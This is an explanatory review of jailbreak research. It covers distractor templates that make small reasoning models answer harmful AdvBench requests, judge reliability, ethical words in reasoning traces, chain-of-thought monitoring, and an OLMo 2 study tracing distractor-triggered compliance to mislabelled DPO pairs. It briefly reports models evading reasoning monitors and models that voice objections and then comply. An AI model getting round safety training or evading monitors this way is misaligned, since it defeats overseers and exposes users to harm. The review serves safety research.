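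Each template combined several kinds of added text, and Rowney and Ying did not test any of them alone. Their results also cannot show which kind had an effect, if any did, or whether neutral text of the same length would have worked as well. They write that the attack does not depend on specific wording. Their use of 50 templates supports this somewhat, but success rates for each template would test it better.

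### Unsafe and actionable replies

Rowney and Ying define a success as a reply that gives "specific, actionable information on a harmful topic", as judged by Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 only detects unsafe content. Studies that use it as a judge generally count any reply it labels "unsafe" as a success, as *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) does, so the two rates are best read as the shares of replies labeled unsafe. The share of actionable replies is probably lower, although the judge may also have missed some.

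Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence of the judge's accuracy on this type of model. They labelled replies from six reasoning models, including the small DeepSeek one, and Llama Guard agreed with the labels in 88.2% of 272 cases. This was the best result among four judges (matching refusal phrases gave 70.2%). They had excluded replies they could not label confidently, so agreement across all replies would probably have been lower. An error rate of 12% is large next to a success rate of 7.5%. If the judge flagged 4% of safe replies and 90% of harmful ones, as in the earlier illustration, the true rates would be about 4% for the DeepSeek model and 11% for Ministral. Rowney and Ying do not report a check against human labels, so the judge's error rates on their replies could be higher or lower than these.

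### What AdvBench contains

Rowney and Ying mistakenly cite a 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues on adversarial changes to text as the source of AdvBench. They almost certainly used the well-known 2023 collection of harmful instructions by Zou and colleagues, since they write that each prompt hides "a single malicious instruction", which fits that collection. The paper by Zou and colleagues is missing from their reference list.

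Zou and colleagues' AdvBench consists of 500 harmful strings, which an attack must make the model reproduce exactly, and a list of harmful instructions, which most later studies use. Zou and colleagues report 500 instructions, but the released file contains 520, as *SEMA* (2026) points out. A language model wrote the instructions from examples the researchers supplied. The stated themes are profanity, graphic depictions, threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime, and dangerous or illegal suggestions.

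The collection has no official division by topic, but other researchers have sorted it. *HauntAttack* (2025) groups the 520 instructions into seven categories, including:

- cyberattacks and malware
- violence, including weapons and terrorism
- fraud and deception, such as identity theft
- misinformation and hate speech
- self-harm and other dangerous behavior
- illegal activities and contraband, such as drug manufacturing

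This range is broad and overlaps considerably with the categories in *HarmBench*, whose creators based theirs on AI companies' usage policies and research on misuse. AdvBench's main gap is in the most dangerous topics. HarmBench has a category for chemical and biological weapons, while *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) notes that AdvBench lacks instructions about many large-scale risks, such as the creation of biological weapons.

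AdvBench also contains far fewer distinct requests than its length suggests. The same paper reports 24 instructions that mention the word "bomb", many of them rewordings of one another. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) scored how similar each instruction in the collection was to every other. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% had a near-identical partner. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% had no close match, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems.

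Golchin and Wetter write that most creators of such datasets handle the range of topics well. They object that a model's reply to one of these near-copies adds little information beyond its reply to another. This adds another source of correlation to Rowney and Ying's experiment, because prompts with different templates may contain almost the same request. Golchin and Wetter also found that the harmful purpose is far more explicit in the instructions than it usually is in real attackers' requests, so a success rate on AdvBench may not hold for the requests that models receive in practice.

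Rowney and Ying do not say how many of the 520 instructions they used. Each of the 50 templates holds about 100 prompts, so they could have put the same 100 instructions into every template, or put each of the 520 into about ten templates. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that studies publish the text of every request and explain how they selected the requests, which would show how many instructions were used here.

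In their abstract, Rowney and Ying claim to have obtained specific, actionable responses "on a wide variety of harmful topics". If they drew on all of AdvBench, they did ask about many topics, but the paper has no breakdown showing whether the models answered on many. Rates can vary widely between topics. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, the full R1's rate of harmful replies to plain HarmBench requests ranged from 5.3% in the lowest category to 58.8% for misinformation. If the spread were similar here, most of the DeepSeek model's roughly 375 successes would have come from a few topics, with very few from the rest.

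## What the models' written reasoning shows

Rowney and Ying examined what the two models wrote before their final answers. Llama Guard 3 classified about 7.5% of the DeepSeek model's runs and 13.4% of Ministral's as jailbroken. In those runs, words about ethics and the law appeared far more often than in replies to harmless requests, even though the models went on to comply. Rowney and Ying take this as a sign that the models keep some of their ability to recognize malicious requests, and they suggest that defences could use this change in vocabulary.

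### The word counts

They counted n-grams (sequences of one or more words), although every n-gram in their results table is a single word. Half of the listed words concern ethics or the law, and the other half are "outliers", which appeared in the reasoning but not in the prompts or distractors. The table below gives a selection.

| Model | Word | Average per jailbroken reply | Average per control reply | Standard deviation, control | z-score |
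|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | ethical | 3.0566 | 0.0909 | 0.4719 | 6.28 |
| DeepSeek | legal | 0.8922 | 0.0250 | 0.2107 | 4.12 |
| DeepSeek | provocative | 0.3774 | 0.0010 | 0.0316 | 11.91 |
| DeepSeek | such | 2.1051 | 0.2987 | 0.6721 | 2.69 |
| Ministral | ethical | 1.0187 | 0.0085 | 0.1292 | 7.82 |
| Ministral | illegal | 0.5295 | 0.0016 | 0.0498 | 10.60 |
| Ministral | normative | 0.1928 | 0.00004 | 0.0060 | 31.99 |

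The z-score is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the control replies. For "ethical" in the DeepSeek model,

z = (3.0566 − 0.0909) / 0.4719 ≈ 6.28

The paper does not give the number of replies behind these averages, but the DeepSeek figures are consistent with whole-number counts in 371 jailbroken and 1,001 control replies. If those totals are right, the model used "ethical" 1,134 times in the jailbroken replies and 91 times in the control replies.

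### What the z-scores measure

The standard deviation in the formula measures how much individual control replies differ from one another. A z-score of 6.28 therefore means that a control reply that used "ethical" as often as the average jailbroken reply would be very unusual. Testing whether the two averages differ would instead require dividing by a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average and shrinks as the number of replies grows. With 1,001 replies, the standard error of the control average would be 0.4719 / √1001, or about 0.015. The test also needs the standard error of the jailbroken average, but Rowney and Ying do not report how much the jailbroken replies varied.

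They convert each z-score into a p-value using the normal distribution, which gives 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for "ethical". This method assumes that the counts in control replies follow a bell curve, but most control replies do not contain the word at all. The problem is worse for rarer words. For "provocative" in the DeepSeek model, the control figures match what one use in about 1,000 replies would produce, and the printed p-value is 1.08 × 10⁻³². If one more control reply had used the word once, the z-score would have fallen from 11.9 to 8.4 and the p-value would have risen to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. For "normative" in Ministral, the p-value is 1.54 × 10⁻²²⁴, and the control average is about one use in 25,000 replies.

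The differences are probably real, because a rise from 0.09 to 3.06 uses per reply is too large to come from a few stray words. But the averages don't show how the uses are distributed. An average of three could mean three uses in nearly every jailbroken reply, or thirty uses in a tenth of them and none in the rest. A monitor that searches for the word would catch almost every jailbreak in the first case and miss nine out of ten in the second. A few of the 50 templates could also account for most of the uses.

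### Other explanations for the ethical words

The control requests were harmless, so the comparison mixes the effect of the jailbreak with that of the request's subject. A model asked about fraud is more likely to write "illegal" than one asked about gardening, whether or not it goes on to help.

The distractors may have introduced the words too. Rowney and Ying write that their settings included academic contexts and ethical discussion. They ran their harmless requests both plain and disguised, but do not say which version the control figures came from. The low counts suggest the plain version, since a model given a prompt about ethics would probably write "ethical" more than once in eleven replies. In that case, the jailbroken and control prompts differed both in the harm of the request and in whether they contained distractors, and the table cannot separate their effects.

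The outlier words weaken this objection, because a model cannot have copied them from the prompt. But a model might well choose "normative", "neutrality" and "speculative" for any abstract or academic exercise, even a harmless one.

Longer reasoning could also raise the counts. In the DeepSeek model, the average for "such", a word unrelated to ethics, rose about sevenfold. The paper labels its figures "normalized frequency per response" without explaining the normalization, so it is unclear whether they are adjusted for length. Length is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since the average for "ethical" rose about 34-fold.

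Ministral does not appear to be a reasoning model, which makes its written reasoning harder to interpret. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on overseeing models through their reasoning, warns that when a prompt makes an ordinary model write out its reasoning, training has shaped that text, like the model's other output, to look helpful and harmless. Ministral's ethical remarks could therefore be little more than disclaimers.

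Rowney and Ying did not compare how often ethical words appear in jailbroken replies and in refusals, which would have been the most useful comparison. The judge flagged no reply to about 92% of the disguised harmful requests to the DeepSeek model, and many of those replies were presumably refusals. If the refusals contained even more ethical words than the jailbroken replies, the words would be a sign of resistance that sometimes fails. Equal rates would mean that the words are related to the request but don't indicate whether the model will comply. Rowney and Ying already had these replies, so the comparison would have required no new runs.

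Models also write about ethics before giving a harmful answer when there is no distractor. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 plain harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models, including distilled DeepSeek models. In many of the harmful replies, the model's reasoning included an innocent purpose the user had never mentioned, such as testing a shop's security. A framing distractor provides the same kind of justification. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning had also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. Writing about ethics and then complying may be common in models whose reasoning training included little about safety.

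### How early the outcome can be read

Rowney and Ying describe the ethical words as "heightened ethical scrutiny", which implies that the model was weighing whether to help. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, June 2026) tested whether such passages affect the outcome in four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Of its 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 were disguised requests from WildJailbreak, so the results are more relevant to framing distractors than most work on plain requests. The study also included several thousand harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. It used a vote of four guard models to decide whether each final answer, excluding the reasoning, was a refusal.

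In their first experiment, Ri and colleagues tested whether they could predict if a model would refuse or comply before it had written any reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the model's internal activations at the first token of the reasoning. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen compliant reply (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. Its yes-or-no predictions were between 76% and 88% accurate, taking the average of its accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliant replies. A second classifier, given only the text of the first token, did little better than chance, so the information was in the activations and not in the word itself.

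A predictable outcome is not necessarily a settled one, so the next experiment looked at the effect of the reasoning. For each prompt, Ri and colleagues generated eight pieces of reasoning, cut each one off at various points, and generated eight final answers from each shortened version. If a share q of the eight answers are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

4 × q × (1 − q)

which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenting answer out of eight gives 0.44, and coin flips would average 0.875. After only the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models. Most openings therefore led to the same outcome nearly every time.

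Strictly, this shows only that answers from the same opening agree with one another, not that they agree with the answer the model would have given after finishing its reasoning. Ri and colleagues partly fill this gap by comparing 32 replies per prompt with reasoning and 32 without. They found that reasoning left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where reasoning did change the outcome, three of the models tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both, so no model improved on both kinds of prompt.

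The third experiment is the closest to Rowney and Ying's finding. Three commercial language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts contained at least one swing from one side to the other. For each swing, Ri and colleagues generated 100 final answers from the reasoning just before it and 100 from the reasoning just after. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. In a check, all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of the sentences, so the labels are somewhat noisy, and mislabelled swings would tend to look ineffective. Even so, a model can evidently raise an ethical objection and then drop it without becoming much more or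 less likely to refuse.

A minority of swings did matter, and 87% to 98% of those moved the answers in the direction the text implied. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, attribute more influence to the reasoning. They generated five pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each piece. For a given prompt, answers that followed the same reasoning varied much less than answers that followed different reasoning, so what the model wrote in its reasoning influenced whether it refused.

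They then selected prompts where this influence was especially strong. In a distilled DeepSeek model based on Llama, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. For one harmful request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average StrongREJECT compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model Rowney and Ying tested. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually.

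The two studies are compatible. At the first token, the activations depend almost entirely on the prompt, so a probe can detect that a model tends to refuse a certain request but not which of several runs will be the exception. For requests near the boundary, the first sentences of reasoning can determine whether the model refuses. However, neither study used Rowney and Ying's distractors, and Ri and colleagues included distilled DeepSeek models in only one supplementary analysis, which did not cover the 7B Qwen version. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal refusal score stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer, which would fit with ethical reasoning that ends in compliance.

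### What a monitor could use

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious cases. It can be useful because the reasoning may contain information that the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models on questions with misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Similarly, when a model complies with a harmful request, its answer might omit any doubts that appeared in its reasoning.

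Rowney and Ying's figures allow a rough estimate of how a monitor that flags the word "ethical" would perform, though they did not build one. The average and standard deviation for the word in the DeepSeek control replies imply that between about 4% and 8% of those replies contained it. If one request in 1,000 is a disguised harmful one, and the word appears every time the model complies with such a request, the monitor would raise at most one correct alarm and at least 35 false ones per 1,000 requests. Harmless questions about ethics or law would cause many more false alarms.

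A more capable reader predicts whether an answer will be safe better than a word count does, but still not reliably. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave monitors a plain harmful request and the model's complete reasoning, and asked them to predict whether the answer would be safe. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted safe answers that were safe with the share of safe answers that the monitor identified, on a scale up to 100. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, random guessing scored 22.7, GPT-4.1-nano 43.8, the best trained text classifier 44.0 and a probe of the model's activations 56.3. By precision-recall AUC, however, one of the text classifiers matched the probe for this model and beat it for the distilled DeepSeek model based on Llama, so the advantage of reading activations is uncertain for both.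 Graduate students who read 60 examples also did worse than a probe, and those who had first studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not.

Reasoning text could become less reliable in models that can control what they write. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade the company's reasoning monitors, mostly in tests where they were told to try.

In small open-weight models, ethical language in the reasoning is reasonable evidence that a request touches on something sensitive, but it doesn't reliably predict a refusal. A monitor that treated such language as a sign of safety would pass the replies that Rowney and Ying counted as jailbroken. The language is more useful as a reason to check the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* recommends flagging any divergence between reasoning and answer, and an ethical objection followed by full compliance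 is a clear example. Researchers would still need to measure how often harmless requests produce the same pattern, and Rowney and Ying's disguised harmless requests would be a good place to start.

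## The training-data experiment on OLMo 2

Adding a word limit made OLMo 2 answer some harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Xiao and Aranguri call this distractor-triggered compliance, and they traced much of it to the DPO stage of training. They had checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from just before and just after DPO, as well as the data used in that stage.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the SFT and DPO checkpoints both refused almost every harmful request that stood alone. With a formatting distractor added, the SFT checkpoint still refused, but the DPO checkpoint gave harmful replies 7.63% of the time. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the DPO checkpoint's rate was about 25%.

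### The test prompts and the judge

The 120 test prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Xiao and Aranguri searched it for prompts with an added constraint on length, tone or format, usually in brackets, then used GPT-5-mini to check whether the rest of each prompt was a harmful request. Each model answered every prompt 100 times. GPT-5-mini rated each reply from 0 (completely safe) to 100 (extremely harmful), and replies above 50 counted as harmful.

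The score measures how toxic a reply is, not how useful it would be to someone planning harm, so these rates come closest to the unsafe-content standard. The SFT checkpoint's rate stayed near zero even with distractors, so the judge does not flag refusals just because the prompt contains a word limit.

Xiao and Aranguri also asked one person to label 500 replies, 250 that the judge had labelled harmful and 250 that it had labelled safe. The person and the judge agreed on 90.6% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. This is good agreement, but the paper does not break down the 47 disagreements by type, so it is unclear how far the 7.63% is from the true rate. The true rate would be about 6.2% if all 47 were safe replies that the judge had flagged, and about 25% if all 47 were harmful replies that it had missed. The second figure is so much higher because the judge labelled about 12 times as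 many replies safe as harmful. A rate near the lower end seems more plausible, since most of the replies labelled safe were presumably plain refusals, which are hard to misjudge.

The average also hides large differences between requests. For example, the DPO model complied with a request for false claims about a business competitor in 95% of replies when a distractor was added and in none without it.

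The 7B model's score on standard safety tests barely changed, from 94.6 before DPO to 93.7 after it, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the model family. This supports Xiao and Aranguri's point that tests that present harmful requests on their own can miss the failure.

### How the preference pairs came about

Xiao and Aranguri count 378,341 preference pairs in the DPO data. The technical report lists 366,700 prompts for the 7B model and 377,700 for the 13B model, so Xiao and Aranguri may have used a different release of the data than the original 7B model did. This would not affect their comparisons, because they trained their own baseline model on the same pairs. The 7.63% rate is for that baseline.

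Models from a pool of 20, of different families and sizes, replied to each prompt. GPT-4o, rather than a person, rated the replies for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, but not for harmfulness. The reply with the highest average rating became the accepted one in each pair, and the rejected one was drawn at random from the rest.

A refusal can easily score lower than a harmful reply under this system. In a hypothetical case, GPT-4o rates a reply that carries out a harmful request 5 out of 5 for helpfulness and instruction-following and 4 for truthfulness and honesty, an average of 4.5. A refusal might get 5 for truthfulness and honesty but only 1 for the other two, an average of 3. The harmful reply would then become the accepted one, and the pair would reward compliance without anyone intending it.

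The random draw can make the problem worse. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the recipe that OLMo 2 adapted, in which four models answer each prompt. If three refuse and one complies, and GPT-4o rates the compliant reply highest, the rejected reply must be a refusal. A request that most models refuse can therefore still produce a training pair that teaches the model not to refuse.

The same recipe included many prompts with added constraints. The "IF-Augmented" (instruction-following) part of the Tülu 3 preference data contains 65,530 pairs. OLMo 2's choice of prompts differed only slightly, so its DPO data probably also trained the model extensively to follow instructions about the form of an answer.

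### What DPO does with a mislabelled pair

The formula for DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), contains nothing that could correct such a pair. Let x be a prompt, y⁺ the accepted reply and y⁻ the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, in this case the SFT checkpoint. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

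where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β is a positive constant that controls how far the model may drift from the SFT checkpoint. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Each fraction compares the probability of a reply now with its probability before DPO, so the loss falls when the accepted reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

In one of the pairs that Xiao and Aranguri print, the prompt asks for an insult in medieval British style. The accepted reply is a string of comic, archaic insults, and the rejected reply is a one-sentence refusal. At the start of DPO, π and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the insult while halving that of the refusal, the difference in brackets becomes log 2 − log ½ = 1.386, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.1386) = 0.626. If training instead doubled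 the probability of the refusal and halved that of the insult, the loss would rise to 0.765, so DPO moves the model towards the insult.

The loss measures change from the SFT checkpoint, so that model's strong tendency to refuse does not protect it from mislabelled pairs at the start of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that each pair's influence on the model depends on how wrongly the model currently orders the two replies, as measured by the fractions in the formula. These fractions all equal 1 at the start, so in this respect a mislabelled pair has the same weight as a correct one.

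The DPO loss also treats every token of the rejected reply alike, regardless of which tokens made the reply worse. *GAW-PO* (2026) notes this problem and proposes different weights for different tokens. Refusals open with much the same words whatever the request, so lowering the probability of those words after a rude but trivial request could also lower it after more serious ones. Xiao and Aranguri did not test this.

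### Tracing the change to training pairs

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They represented the change in behavior and each training pair as vectors, then looked for pairs whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the change.

They started with a prompt that the two checkpoints answered differently. They fed this prompt and the DPO model's reply through the SFT model, and averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the reply. They did the same with the SFT model's own reply and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is

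v_behavior = average activations(new reply) − average activations(old reply)

Each training pair receives the same treatment, again with the SFT model:

v_pair = average activations(accepted reply) − average activations(rejected reply)

A pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score suggests that training on the pair pushes the model towards the new behavior.

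Real activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the calculation works the same way in two. Suppose the average activations are (6, 1) for a new, compliant reply and (2, 4) for the old refusal. Then v_behavior = (4, −3), which has length 5. The table shows three invented training pairs.

| Training pair | Accepted reply | Rejected reply | v_pair | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
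| Prefers an insult to a refusal | (5, 1) | (2, 5) | (3, −4) | 0.96 |
| Prefers a long greeting to a short one | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) | 0 |
| Prefers a refusal to an insult | (1, 6) | (4, 2) | (−3, 4) | −0.96 |

For the first pair, the dot product is 4 × 3 + (−3) × (−4) = 24, so the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The method would rank this pair first and remove it or swap its labels. Cosine similarity measures the direction of a pair's influence but ignores its strength (the vector's length), so a pair with the vector (0.3, −0.4) would also score 0.96.

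A single prompt would give a noisy vector, so Xiao and Aranguri averaged over many. They had xAI's Grok write 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories and added one to three of 12 formatting distractors to each. Both checkpoints answered every request 100 times with the distractors and 100 times without. Xiao and Aranguri kept a request only if the toxicity score was zero in every condition except the DPO model with distractors. This left 150 requests, whose vectors they averaged into one. They call this average a probe, but it is not a trained classifier like the probes used to study written reasoning.

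They tested whether this vector influenced the behavior by adding it, multiplied by two, to the SFT model's activations at layer 20. The rate of harmful replies to requests with distractors rose from 0% to 29%, while the rate for plain requests hardly changed. The vector can therefore produce the failure in a model that did not have it. This method, called steering, is also used in research on the refusal direction. They chose layer 20 because steering worked well there, so the 29% is close to the best result they could get rather than a typical one.

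They then used the vector to score all 378,341 pairs. Most of the top-ranked pairs contained a harmful request, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, an accepted reply that complied, and a rejected reply that refused. The five highest-scoring pairs, with scores between 0.57 and 0.59, contained requests for crude or sexual comedy or for mockery of a public figure.

Whether such pairs are mislabelled is partly a matter of taste. At the other end of the ranking, where the data favors refusal, Xiao and Aranguri list a pair whose accepted reply declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. Most people would probably consider that refusal a mistake.

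### Removing and swapping pairs

A high score shows only that a pair resembles the behavior. To test whether the pairs caused it, Xiao and Aranguri changed the training data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. In some runs they removed the top-ranked pairs, and in others they swapped the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs. They compared the probe's ranking with random selection and two other rankings. LESS estimates a pair's influence from gradients (the directions in which training on it would change the model's parameters), while GPT-5-mini scored how much more toxic the accepted reply was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies after retraining, which was 7.63% with the unmodified data.

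| Selection of pairs | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity scores | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, lowered the rate to 2.86%, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.67%. This is strong evidence that the content of the selected pairs mattered, not just the amount of data removed.

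Swapping the labels of the same 30,000 pairs lowered the rate further, to 1.66%, which Xiao and Aranguri report as a 78% reduction. But swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%, so nearly half of the drop would have happened without any ranking. Random swapping probably lowers the rate because reversed labels cancel some of what DPO would otherwise teach, including the tendency to comply. Removal cut the rate by 3.8 percentage points and swapping by 3.3, each compared with its own random control.

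The results also vary too much to support fine distinctions. Random removal should have little effect, but the three random removals gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, which suggests that repeating the training can shift the result by a percentage point or more. The printed 95% interval for the baseline, ±0.36 points, doesn't account for this variation and is narrower than even the interval of about ±0.5 points that 12,000 fully independent replies would give. Xiao and Aranguri report no repeated runs on the same data, which would have been the best way to measure the variation.

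This makes it hard to say which ranking is best. The probe did best with 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed. Swapping 12,000 pairs chosen by the probe left a rate of 6.33%, worse than swapping random pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that small swaps provide too few correct labels to overcome the remaining bad ones. That does not explain why the gradient method reached 2.57% with the same number of pairs.

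Toxicity scores look attractive to a developer who wants a quick repair. Using them to remove 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, cut the rate by more than half, and the method requires no access to the model's activations.

The probe's main advantage is supposed to be its price, but that price leaves out the cost of building it. Scoring all the pairs took about 12 hours on an H100, a data-center graphics processor, and cost about $30, compared with about $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the toxicity scores. In the search for the 150 requests used to build the probe, however, GPT-5-mini scored 3.2 million replies (100 replies to each of 8,000 requests, from two checkpoints under two conditions). Scoring the training data for toxicity required only about 757,000 replies. At the same price per reply, the search would have cost about $2,100 in scoring alone. The gradient method used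 the same 150 requests, so it shares that cost and the probe is still cheaper. Compared with toxicity scores, the probe would save money only if a developer could reuse it on other datasets or build it from far fewer replies.

*Concept Influence* also reported encouraging results for tracing behavior to data with little compute. Efficient approximations often performed about as well as influence functions, an established gradient-based method that requires a lot of compute.

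### Dropping whole source models

Each reply came from one of 20 models, so Xiao and Aranguri also checked whether some models contributed disproportionately to the problem. They calculated the fraction of each model's accepted replies that appeared in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair containing a reply from any of the four models with the highest fractions, and retrained.

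A variant of the probe keeps the 150 vectors separate and scores each pair by its highest similarity to any of them. It selected GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B and two InternLM models. Removing their data lowered the rate of harmful replies to 1.17%, the lowest of any repair. The original probe selected Gemma 2 9B instead of GPT-4o, and removing the data from its selection lowered the rate to 2.33%.

The experiment had no control for this repair, such as dropping four models at random, and the repair removes far more data than the other repairs. The four models dropped in the best result supplied the accepted reply in 92,622 pairs, about 24% of the total, and the repair also removed pairs in which they supplied the rejected reply. The two other rankings selected models that supplied only 8% and 13% of the accepted replies, and reached 3.03% and 3.28%. The amount of data removed may therefore explain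 some of the difference between the rankings.

Bad examples were rare even in the selected models' replies. The worst model, InternLM 2.5 20B, had 1.87% of its accepted replies among the top 3,000, compared with an average of 0.79% across all models. Dropping a source on this basis discards many good pairs to remove a few bad ones.

### What the repairs cost

Xiao and Aranguri tested the retrained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on XSTest, which measures over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous. All numbers in the table are percentages, and the ranked pairs are those the probe selected.

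| Model | Harmful replies | GSM8K, correct | XSTest, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | near 0 | 53.8 | 14.4 |
| DPO, unmodified data | 7.63 | 72.5 | 6.8 |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.67 | 72.0 | 8.8 |
| 30,000 ranked pairs removed | 2.86 | 72.9 | 9.2 |
| 30,000 random pairs swapped | 4.96 | 68.5 | 10.8 |
| 30,000 ranked pairs swapped | 1.66 | 68.2 | 11.2 |

Removing pairs did not lower the mathematics score. Over-refusal rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, but the standard errors are almost two points and random removal produced nearly the same increase, so this may be chance. Swapping did clearer harm, lowering the mathematics score by about four points and raising over-refusal to 11.2%. Random swapping did almost as much, so the harm comes mainly from reversing labels rather than from the choice of pairs. On both tests, swapping moved the model's scores part of the way back to those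 of the SFT checkpoint, as one would expect if it weakened the effect of DPO in general. But scores on an instruction-following test did not fall, so the weakening was not uniform.

Dropping the four source models in the best result left the mathematics score at 74.2%. Xiao and Aranguri give no over-refusal score for that repair. On this evidence, removing ranked pairs is the safest choice, because it achieved most of the improvement, had a proper control and had little or no downside.

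### Why the distractor makes a difference

The repairs show that the preference data caused much of the failure, but they provide less evidence about why the model complied only when a request included a formatting distractor.

Mismatched generalization in SFT cannot fully explain why the distractors work, because the SFT checkpoint refused both with and without them. If they worked only because the refusal examples in SFT had never included word limits, that checkpoint should have failed too.

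Xiao and Aranguri tested whether DPO taught the model to comply with one particular combination, a harmful request with detailed instructions, which appears in many of the top-ranked pairs. Their ranking targeted replies that were both toxic and obedient to specific instructions. It worked about as well as toxicity alone when they removed pairs, and mostly slightly worse when they swapped them. It should have done better if the combination were what mattered.

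Alternatively, DPO may have weakened refusal in general. The model would then still refuse almost all plain harmful requests, but adding a distractor would be enough to make it comply with some of them. The drop in over-refusal from 14.4% to 6.8% fits this explanation, because DPO also made the model less likely to refuse harmless questions. The steering test fits both explanations. Xiao and Aranguri take it to show that their vector is specific to distractors, but a general push towards compliance could also have its first visible effect on requests that the model was already close to answering.

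To decide between the explanations, one run could remove only the mislabelled pairs whose prompts contain formatting instructions, and another could remove only those whose prompts do not. If both removals reduced the failure equally, the general explanation would be more likely.

### How far the result extends

The 120 test prompts cover a narrow part of what people might ask. Xiao and Aranguri acknowledge in their later write-up that all of them have a very specific format. The two printed in the original paper ask for hurtful remarks and differ only in the situation. If many of the others are equally similar, the prompts amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests. Reassuringly, harmful replies also jumped when a distractor was present in a separate set of more natural prompts.

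Many of the test prompts ask for insults rather than dangerous knowledge. Such replies can hurt people, but the experiment does not show that a word limit would make OLMo 2 give instructions for a weapon. The 8,000 requests that Grok wrote covered a wider range of harms, and 150 of them (under 2%) met the strict conditions for building the probe. Breaking those 150 down by category would show whether the failure extends to more serious subjects.

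The experiment also stops after DPO, one stage before the finished model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the Allen Institute's released Instruct models then go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct mathematics and following checkable constraints. During this stage, the 32B model's safety score fell from 91.9 to 85.9, while the 7B model's hardly changed. Training models to satisfy constraints might well make formatting distractors more effective, but checking this would require testing the finished models.

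The original paper credits its clustering method with discovering the failure. The method calculates the similarity between many test prompts and training pairs, then groups those with similar patterns so that a person can look for unexpected changes. It found other changes, such as longer replies to greetings and about six times as much bold text. But in the later write-up, Xiao and Aranguri explain that they first noticed distractor-triggered compliance through the format of the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They do not claim that clustering alone would have found it, so the discovery method has less support than the tracing method.

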